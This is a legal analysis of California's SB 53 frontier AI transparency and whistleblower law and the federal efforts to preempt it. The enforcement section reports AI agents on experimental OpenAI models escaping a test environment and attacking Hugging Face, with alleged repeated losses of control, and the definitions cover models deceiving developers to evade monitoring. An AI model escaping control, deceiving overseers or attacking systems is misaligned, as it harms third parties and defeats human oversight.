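# Federal preemption challenges to California's frontier AI reporting and whistleblower law (SB 53)

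## What SB 53 requires and how an employee's warning reaches the state

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is a state law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. It makes the companies that develop such models publish and report safety information, and it protects some of their employees when they warn the authorities about a danger or a violation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its transparency chapter, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is in the Business and Professions Code from section 22757.10. Its whistleblower chapter is in the Labor Code from section 1107. (A further part, on a public computing cluster, has no bearing on the dispute.)

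The dispute is over whether federal law can preempt SB 53. Valid federal law preempts, or overrides, state law that it expressly bars, conflicts with, or leaves no room for. Since 2025 the White House, members of Congress and some AI companies have looked for ways to override state AI laws, and a December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. States have resisted. In *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), the California Department of Justice announced that Attorney General Rob Bonta had joined a coalition of 36 state attorneys general against a preemption provision proposed for the annual defense bill. As of early December 2026 nobody is known to have sued to block SB 53, so for now the preemption arguments can only be assessed against the law's text.

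SB 53 is the successor to SB 1047, a bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener, that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. An analysis for the California Legislature described SB 53 as "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", using transparency to promote safety. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a design in which companies choose their own risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. The state does not license models or prescribe safety tests. New York and Illinois have since taken up similar frameworks, so a ruling on SB 53 would matter outside California too.

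### Who and what the law covers

Coverage depends on the amount of computation used in training and, for the heavier duties, on revenue. Section 22757.11 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data and general uses) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training such a model. A large frontier developer is one that had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenues.

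Most of the law's other provisions depend on two definitions. The first, "catastrophic risk," means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, had a human done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which removes one obvious source of conflict with Washington.

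A "critical safety incident" is what a company has to report once something has gone wrong. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
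- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The whistleblower chapter repeats both definitions with small changes that favor the employee. It refers to foundation models where the transparency chapter refers to frontier models, so an employee of a frontier developer can warn about a model below the threshold of 10^26 operations. It also covers a theft of model weights that damages only property.

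### Two streams of information

Under SB 53, companies ordinarily report to the California Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. An employee's warning to the state goes to the Attorney General instead.

| Report | Who sends it | Where it goes | When | Who can enforce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developer | Company website | Review at least yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | Attorney General |
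| Transparency report | Any frontier developer; more detail from large ones | Company website | At or before release of a new or substantially modified model | Attorney General, against large developers |
| Critical safety incident report | Any frontier developer | OES | Within 15 days of discovery | Attorney General, against large developers |
| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Any frontier developer | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours | Attorney General, against large developers |
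| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developer | OES, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Attorney General |
| Employee report | Covered employee | Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company | Voluntary, no deadline | The employee, by suing over a gag or retaliation |

The framework is the main document companies provide. A large developer uses it to describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased model weights, and how it responds to incidents, among other topics (section 22757.12). The company chooses the content but must then comply with it, which turns a voluntary safety policy into a legal obligation.

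The transparency report is mostly product information: release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. A company can put all this in the system card it already publishes with a model. Large developers also send summaries to OES of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

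A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large frontier developer also may not mislead about its compliance with its framework. Neither rule applies to a reasonable statement made in good faith. A developer may redact its published documents to remove trade secrets, security-sensitive details and anything federal law requires it to withhold. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

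Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity (section 22757.15). The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish a transparency report, but they face no penalty under that section if they do neither.

### How an employee's warning travels

SB 53 limits the term "covered employee" to an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (section 1107). A member of a safety or security team easily qualifies, but an engineer who finds a problem while working on something else may not. The chapter does not mention contractors or advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrow coverage to late amendments that restricted eligibility and weakened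 safeguards critics had wanted.

Section 1107.1 protects an employee who reports that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the transparency chapter. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report but does not have to be correct.

The law protects the employee only if the information goes to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The employee may reach the Attorney General through the whistleblower hotline that his office runs under an older provision, section 1102.7.

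OES is not on that list. It must give members of the public a way to report critical safety incidents, and an employee could use it, but section 1107.1 would not cover a warning sent only to OES. Any protection would have to come from California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 leaves intact. Employees outside the definition can also still use that law.

The list of protected recipients also omits journalists and outside safety evaluators. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the employees confirmed having been the company's contact with two such groups, Redwood Research and METR, in reviews of a serious security incident. OpenAI says the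 three mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Whoever is right, section 1107.1 does not protect a disclosure to an evaluator, though it could protect the same disclosure to the Attorney General.

No frontier developer, large or small, may make, adopt, enforce or enter into a rule, policy or contract that prevents a protected disclosure to the listed recipients, or retaliate for one. This ban covers even a confidentiality agreement that an employee signed on the first day of work. Developers must also tell covered employees about these rights, through either a standing notice in the workplace (with equivalent notice to new and remote staff) or a yearly written notice that each employee acknowledges.

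Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. Employees can use it on a good-faith belief, which is a lower standard. The company must send the person who raised the concern a monthly update on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share disclosures and responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director the employee has accused.

The Attorney General may share an employee's warning with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The warning is exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a newspaper or competitor cannot obtain it through a records request. SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to act on the warning. It requires OES to review the incident reports that developers file, but has no similar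 requirement for employee reports.

Suppose that a company fires a safety researcher a month after a call to the hotline. The researcher can sue, and has to show by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, more likely than not) that the protected disclosure was a contributing factor in the firing. The burden then moves to the company, which must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much stiffer standard, that it would have fired the researcher anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. (The drafting is clumsy here: section 1107.1(g) refers to an activity "proscribed" by the section as the contributing factor, where the sense requires "protected".)

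The researcher can also ask a superior court for a temporary order during the case. The court must weigh the chilling effect on other covered employees, and reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred is enough for relief. An appeal does not suspend the order. A plaintiff who wins may recover attorney's fees. The chapter sets no fine or scale of damages, but its remedies are in addition to those under other California laws. The main difference from the transparency chapter is that none of this depends on the Attorney General's willingness to sue.

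The whistleblower chapter depends partly on the transparency chapter, although the two are in different codes. It takes its definitions of "foundation model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" from the transparency chapter, and one of the two subjects it protects employees for reporting is a violation of that chapter. If the company duties were removed, that protection would have little left to cover. The protection for reporting dangers depends less on the transparency chapter, because the Labor Code has its own definition of catastrophic risk.

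### The clauses that look to federal law

The drafters expected federal rules, so section 22757.13(h) lets OES adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident reporting. The federal document must address catastrophic risk and set reporting standards substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, but it need not require reports to California. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated federal standard complies with section 22757.13 as long as it meets that standard, and a failure to do so violates California law. OES must revoke the designation if the federal standard later weakens.

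The federal substitute covers only incident reporting. SB 53's requirements for the framework, the transparency report and the internal-use summaries would still apply, as would its whistleblower chapter. California can also choose whether to accept a federal standard, and a weak one would not qualify. The provision therefore offers little to a company hoping that one light federal rule will replace fifty state ones.

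Section 5 of the act contains the clauses that apply to both chapters. Under subdivision (e), the act does not apply "to the extent" that federal law preempts it. This would be true without the clause, because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. The clause is useful in practice because a court can read "to the extent" as a reason to set aside only the part of the act that conflicts with federal law.

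Subdivision (d) concedes more, because a frontier developer's federal contract prevails if SB 53 "strictly conflicts" with what the contract requires. For example, a federal agency buying AI services could insist on a secrecy term that forbids disclosures to state officials. If a court found a strict conflict, SB 53, including its employee protections, would yield to that contract without a new act of Congress. The word "strictly" should exclude contracts that only make compliance awkward.

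Subdivision (a) is the severability clause, which addresses whether the rest of the law survives when a court strikes down one part. Under it, every other provision, and every other application of a provision, should stand if it can take effect without the invalid one. Courts also apply their own test, but the clause makes clear that the Legislature did not intend the invalidation of one chapter to invalidate the other.

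### The enforcement record so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 was made about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's safety framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special safeguards against misaligned behavior for models in that category, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

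OpenAI denied any violation. It said the extra safeguards apply only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that its tests had not found such autonomy in the model. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had only proxies for measuring this autonomy, not a definitive test. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

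The dispute exposes a weakness in the law. Each company writes the framework that binds it, so a loosely worded framework is easier to defend than a precise one. Vague wording is not a complete defense, though, because the good-faith exception in section 22757.12 applies to misleading statements, not to the separate penalty for failing to follow one's own framework. A court will settle the question only if the Attorney General sues, and his office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

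A much larger event occurred in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the state's later complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Yet Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is understandable because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and the fourth requires deception that materially increases catastrophic risk.

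The whistleblower chapter's test is whether there is a specific and substantial danger, which can exist before anyone is hurt. A covered employee who had seen agents escape the test environment, and who had reasonable cause to think that a catastrophe could follow, could have gone to the Attorney General even though the company had no duty to report anything to OES. For near misses, employee reports may be the only warning the state gets under SB 53.

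OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to expand the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are still in training or evaluation, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. One expert quoted in the article suggested a possible commercial motive, since smaller competitors would find such rules harder to afford.

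The Attorney General meanwhile used older powers. His office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents. In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) reported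 that OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major lab has identified.

The number of employees who have used the new channel is not yet public. Beginning January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual anonymized, aggregated summary of the employee reports his office has reviewed. OES must send a similar summary of critical safety incidents beginning the same date.

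### The routes to displacement

Opponents of SB 53 have four legal routes for displacing all or part of it:

- Existing federal law: a statute or regulation already in force overrides SB 53 wherever it expressly bars the state's rules, conflicts with them or leaves no room for them.
- The dormant Commerce Clause: the Constitution itself limits state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it, even when Congress has passed nothing.
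- The First Amendment: the right to free speech restricts compelled disclosure, a legal duty to state or report information.
- A new federal statute: Congress could bar states from making or enforcing laws like SB 53, either permanently or for a set period.

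## What the December 2025 executive order can and cannot do

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, directs federal lawyers, grant managers and two regulatory agencies to pursue the four existing routes, without adding a fifth. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text printed in the Federal Register, objects to a "patchwork" of 50 state regimes and singles out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. It does not mention SB 53, but sections 4 and 6 concern laws that make AI developers report information, as SB 53 does.

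| Section | What it orders | Deadline | Part of SB 53 within reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | The Justice Department creates a Task Force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Any part |
| 4 | The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Mainly the transparency chapter |
| 5 | Agencies look at withholding broadband and other grants from states with such laws | March 11, 2026, for the broadband notice | None directly |
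| 6 | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a federal reporting standard | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | Company reports and published documents |
| 7 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when its ban on deception overrides state laws | March 11, 2026 | Probably none |

Section 8 also asks for draft legislation, which led to a White House framework in March 2026.

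### Why an order does not override a state law

The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, but it does not list executive orders. An order binds federal officials, but it can displace a state law only if it exercises a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the President. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), after President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. No statute authorized the seizure, and the Court held it unlawful. In an influential concurrence, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Congress has considered preempting state AI laws and has not done so. Its inaction does not quite prohibit the President from preempting them, but it gives him no authority to do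 so.

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is closer to the present dispute because a president did try to displace state law. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must reconsider the convictions of 51 Mexican nationals because the authorities had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, and Texas refused. The Supreme Court sided with Texas, holding that the treaties behind the international ruling were not enforceable in domestic courts without an act of Congress and that the President could not make them enforceable on his own. Bush could at least cite a treaty obligation and his foreign affairs powers, whereas Trump's order rests on a domestic policy preference.

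A regulation that a federal agency adopts under authority from Congress overrides conflicting state law just as a statute does. But an agency cannot preempt state law unless Congress has given it the power to do so, as the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The FCC had tried to make state regulators use its method of writing off the cost of telephone equipment when they set prices for calls within a state, and the Court held that Congress had left those prices to the states. The effect of Sections 6 and 7 of the order therefore depends on the statutes that govern the FCC and the FTC.

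The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reasoned similarly in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022). The FCC had repealed its rules on net neutrality (equal treatment of internet traffic) and reclassified broadband, giving up most of its power to regulate it. Internet providers argued that this hands-off policy overrode California's own net neutrality law. The court disagreed because an agency without the power to regulate something cannot stop a state from regulating it. A "minimally burdensome" federal policy on AI has the same problem until a federal law puts it into effect.

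The administration's best reply is that the order does not claim to preempt anything. Section 3 directs the Attorney General to challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, are preempted by existing federal regulations, or are otherwise unlawful. Those limits on state law existed before the order, and a president can tell the Justice Department to enforce them. Section 9 also requires agencies to act consistently with applicable law.

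This reply is correct about section 3. But if federal lawyers can only enforce existing limits, SB 53 is as vulnerable as it was before Trump signed the order. The case against the law has to rest on the commerce argument, the speech argument or a federal law already in force.

The argument that existing federal law preempts SB 53 looks weak, because Congress has passed no general statute on frontier model safety that SB 53 could obstruct. Narrower conflicts are possible, such as when an incident report to OES would contain classified information. Federal secrecy law would prevail for that material, and section 5(e) of SB 53 already allows for this. The developer would still have to report everything else.

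Companies therefore cannot treat the order as permission to stop complying. State AI laws stay enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, as the law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) advised a week after the signing. Under Section 9(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

### The Task Force and the missing list

The Justice Department set up the Task Force in January 2026. Its "sole responsibility" under the order was to challenge state AI laws. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, pointed out that the Task Force may use any legal basis the department can come up with, not only the two grounds listed in section 3.

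According to *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026), an October 13 memo from Attorney General Todd Blanche merged the Task Force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which the Justice Department announced in early November. (In September Trump had told agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents.) The new group's main work is prosecuting foreign states, criminal gangs and companies that misuse AI. On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance, prepared with the group, on how prosecutors will judge compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI.

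State laws still face a threat after the merger because the larger group takes over the job of suing states, though it may give that job lower priority. The merger also places this work alongside prosecutors who want AI companies to keep tight controls on their systems, and SB 53's reports could be useful evidence of whether the companies do.

The Commerce list was supposed to identify state laws for the Task Force to challenge. Section 4 requires it to cover, at a minimum, laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that "may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information" in a way that violates the Constitution. SB 53 compels developers to report, but listing it would not settle whether that requirement violates the First Amendment.

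The whistleblower chapter fits section 4 less well. Employee reports are voluntary, and the chapter mostly compels communication inside the company, through notices about workers' rights and updates on internal investigations. Commerce could still call the chapter onerous, a word the order does not define.

Several observers predicted the contents beforehand. ZwillGen expected transparency requirements to be among the targets. In March 2026 S&P Global reported a prediction that Colorado's AI law and Illinois's biometric privacy law were among the most likely targets. It also cited a letter from two members of Congress that added New York's RAISE Act. Of these three laws, the RAISE Act most closely resembles SB 53 because it imposes transparency and audit requirements on foundation models.

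No official list is known to have appeared by early December 2026, almost nine months after the deadline, so there is no confirmed federal finding that SB 53 is onerous. Such a finding would not change SB 53's legal status. It could lead to a referral to the Task Force, and it would cause California to lose some federal money under section 5 and start the FCC's 90 days under section 6.

### Federal money as leverage

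Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program in 2021, with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. Section 5 of the order required the Commerce Department to issue a notice making states with listed laws ineligible for the program's "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The condition cannot apply to any state until there is a list. There is no known decision to deny California broadband money because of SB 53.

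The second half of section 5 covers far more money than the first but requires less. Agencies must review their discretionary grants and determine whether they may condition them on a state having no conflicting AI law. A state that already has such a law could instead sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts.

Congress may attach conditions to federal money if it states them clearly and they relate to the purpose of the grant, but the executive branch needs authority from Congress to add its own. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the Ninth Circuit reviewed an order withholding grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement. It found that Congress had not authorized the condition, and that a clause requiring the order to be carried out consistently with law did not make the order valid.

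The AI order is more cautiously worded, since agencies need only determine whether they may impose the condition. Its weak point is the condition's relevance to the funding. Section 5 requires Commerce to explain how fragmented state AI rules threaten broadband projects, presumably to show that connection, but it is hard to see how a duty to report a stolen AI model to OES makes rural fiber harder to build.

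Even a lawful grant condition would not repeal SB 53, and California could turn down the money. If the state accepted it and promised not to enforce the law, the Attorney General would stop seeking civil penalties. Employees could still sue over retaliation, because they would not be parties to the grant agreement.

### A rival reporting standard

Section 6 may pose the most serious threat to company reporting. It directs the FCC's chair to open a proceeding on a possible national standard for what AI developers must report and disclose, which would override conflicting state laws. The chair, Brendan Carr, said the agency would open the proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop. But the 90-day deadline for opening it starts to run only when Commerce publishes its list, and no proceeding is known to have opened by early December 2026.

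The FCC would also need a statute to act under. The Communications Act gives it authority over communication by wire and radio. SB 53 regulates how a model's developer assesses and reports danger, whether or not the model is connected to a telephone network. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide for themselves what such statutes allow instead of deferring to an agency's reading.

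An earlier FCC inquiry suggests the argument the agency might make. In September 2025, in a proceeding about barriers to building wired networks, the FCC asked about state and local laws that govern or limit uses of AI. PYMNTS reported that industry filings urged it to rely on Section 253 of the Communications Act, which targets state rules that prohibit companies from providing telecommunications services. Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing the idea, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). To use Section 253 against SB 53, the FCC would have to show that reporting AI incidents to California prevents someone from offering a telecommunications service, which seems very implausible.

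If the FCC concluded that it had the authority anyway, a federal standard would most naturally displace the incident reports to OES and perhaps the published transparency reports. It would not obviously affect the ban on retaliation, although employees would have fewer state-law violations to report. If the standard were strict enough, OES could also accept it as a substitute under section 22757.13(h), which would avoid part of the conflict.

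### The trade commission's statement on accuracy

The FTC issued its proposed policy statement late, on July 1, 2026, a few hours before a holiday weekend (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the commission would pursue companies that distort their systems' outputs to serve undisclosed aims, such as an ideological agenda, instead of giving users what they ask for or reasonably expect.

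The law firm Steptoe explained in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* that steering outputs in this way could count as deception even when a company does it to comply with a state law. The preemption argument is that a company could then be unable to obey both the state and the FTC, in which case federal law would override the state law. The FTC used Colorado's law as its example, calling such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed that law in May.

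The public comment period closed on July 31. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that Section 5 does not let the FTC preempt state AI laws that Congress has not preempted. It also argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC judge which AI outputs are accurate enough.

*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) supports the first objection. The Food and Drug Administration had asserted, in the preamble to a regulation, that its approval of drug labels preempted state lawsuits over inadequate warnings. The Supreme Court gave that assertion no weight and looked at what Congress had intended. An FTC policy statement is guidance and has a weaker claim to the force of law than a regulation.

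The FTC's theory would not apply to SB 53 even if a court accepted it, because the law does not tell a developer what its model must output. SB 53 might make a company's safety framework binding, including any promise that a model will refuse requests for help with biological weapons. But the company would have chosen that promise itself, and it would have disclosed the aim by publishing the framework, as SB 53 requires. SB 53 also prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, which is much more similar to the FTC's own rule against deception than contrary to it.

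### When the United States can sue a state

The Task Force needs a legal right to sue as well as an argument against the law. Federal courts can hear suits by the United States against a state, and sovereign immunity, which protects states from many private suits, does not block them. In these suits, the federal government usually alleges that a state law obstructs a federal statute or interferes with federal operations, either of which would injure the United States.

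*United States v. California* (Ninth Circuit, 2019) was a suit of this kind. The first Trump administration challenged three California laws that it said obstructed immigration enforcement. One required employers to notify workers of an upcoming federal inspection of employment records within 72 hours of learning about it. The administration argued that these warnings undermined the inspections. The Ninth Circuit refused to block the notice rule because it governed relations between employers and their workers and imposed no duty on the federal government. The court also largely upheld the other two laws at that stage, though it objected to one provision that placed a special burden on immigration detention.

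SB 53's whistleblower chapter is similar to the notice rule. It specifies what employers must tell workers and what conduct they may not punish. Federal immigration law is also far more extensive than anything Congress has enacted on frontier AI, so the government would start with a weaker preemption claim against SB 53 than the one it lost. The court did not consider speech or commerce claims, so the decision does not help California against those.

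A federal suit based on the First Amendment would face a separate difficulty, because the speech rights in question belong to the companies. California would surely cite *United States v. Mattson* (1979), in which the Ninth Circuit held that the federal government needed authorization from Congress to sue Montana officials over the constitutional rights of patients in a state institution. The commerce claim is more open to the federal government, since courts have long recognized its interest in keeping interstate commerce free of obstruction.

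This difficulty mostly disappears if a company sues first, because the company can assert its own rights. The Justice Department can then ask to join the case or file a statement supporting the company. The administration entered its first case under the order this way.

### The Colorado case

Unlike SB 53, Colorado's 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, covered AI systems used in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring, and it required developers and deployers to guard against discrimination. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI made claims under the First Amendment, the dormant Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection. It mainly objected that the law would force it to redesign its model's outputs to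 suit the state's views.

The Justice Department moved to intervene on April 24. Its theory, set out in the department's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), was narrower than xAI's and did not involve preemption. The department argued that Colorado's act violated the Equal Protection Clause in two ways. The act required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups defined by traits such as race and sex, which the department saw as pushing companies to discriminate. It also exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs.

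Equal protection was a convenient ground because a federal civil rights statute lets the Attorney General intervene in private suits that allege unequal treatment based on race, sex and certain other traits. No similar statute covers the speech or commerce claims. The department mentioned the Colorado act's disclosure and reporting requirements, but its announcement did not object to them separately.

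On April 27 Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung halted enforcement of Colorado's AI law at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Weiser's own reason was that legislators were about to rewrite the act. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* quotes the motion, in which he said that he did not intend to enforce the act, or any replacement, until he had finished making rules for it.

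In the two-page *Minute Order*, Chung (2026) found that pausing the case would save the parties money, use the court's time efficiently, and not harm the plaintiff or anyone outside the case. He did not consider whether the act was constitutional or whether xAI was likely to win.

The terms were still generous to xAI. Weiser may not open an investigation or bring an enforcement action over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to make that request. The order also covers any replacement law that the legislature passed in the same session.

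Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's rewritten AI law, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026). The new law drops the requirements for risk management programs and impact assessments (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Companies must instead tell consumers when they use automated technology in important decisions and explain adverse results, and consumers can ask for corrections and human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation where a fix is possible.

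Sources disagree about how much credit the administration deserves for Colorado's rewrite. Squire Patton Boggs attributed the effort partly to federal pressure. LexBlog points out that the effort began earlier, since Polis invited revisions when he signed the original act in 2024 and legislators postponed its effective date in a special session in August 2025. The executive order and the lawsuit probably added urgency to a change that Colorado was already trying to make.

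The lawsuit continued after Colorado replaced the act that prompted it with SB 26-189. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) confirms that the agreed pause on enforcement also covers the new law. McDermott, in *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, expected both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge that law too. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was still suspended in early October and that Weiser's office had scheduled a hearing on its proposed rules for October 26.

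### What Colorado predicts for SB 53

The Colorado case is some evidence of how a challenge to SB 53 would begin. A developer would probably sue first, and the Justice Department would then join with a legal theory suited to SB 53. The equal protection theory would not fit, because SB 53 has no rules on discrimination and no exemption for diversity programs, so the department would have to make an argument that was not in its Colorado announcement.

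The Colorado case offers almost no evidence about whether SB 53 would survive in court, because no judge has ruled on any of the claims. The pause there depended on the state's attorney general, Weiser, who was waiting for a rewrite of the law and still opposed federal preemption in general. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* reported that he led the attorneys general's letter to the FCC and threatened to sue over the executive order. California has no comparable rewrite under way that would weaken SB 53, and Bonta has opposed preemption at every stage, so he has much less reason to agree to a pause. If he agreed to Colorado's terms, his office could not investigate the company reports or employee warnings that the pause covered.

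xAI's contested request for a preliminary injunction in Minnesota is a better comparison. The company sued on July 27, 2026, over a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people. According to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* on the case tracker AI Challenge Watch, the court denied the injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

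By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, so a developer asking for an emergency order against it would have to explain why it had waited that long. But courts treat delay as one factor among several, and the developer could say it sued because of a new investigation or penalty claim.

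## Whether SB 53 unduly burdens interstate commerce

A developer suing over SB 53 would probably claim that the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. xAI made the same claim in Colorado, and the executive order lists it first among its grounds for suing states. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, which Congress could clearly use to regulate frontier AI. Courts also read this grant of power as an unwritten limit on the states, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause.

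The best-known argument that state AI laws unduly burden interstate commerce comes from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) made it for the firm in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, a few weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. They criticized Colorado's AI act, New York's RAISE Act and AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, so some of their points fit SB 53 better than others.

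### The three tests

Under the first test, a state may not favor its own businesses over those of other states. New Jersey failed it by closing its landfills to other states' garbage. SB 53 passes easily because its thresholds are the same for every developer and its heaviest costs fall on California companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That matters because discrimination is the core of the doctrine, as Jed Stiglitz of Cornell University points out in Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025). Perault and Ramaswamy mostly set this test aside, though they suggest that large in-state companies may favor complex rules that keep challengers out. That concern fits SB 53 poorly, since its heavier duties apply only to large companies and OpenAI lobbied against it.

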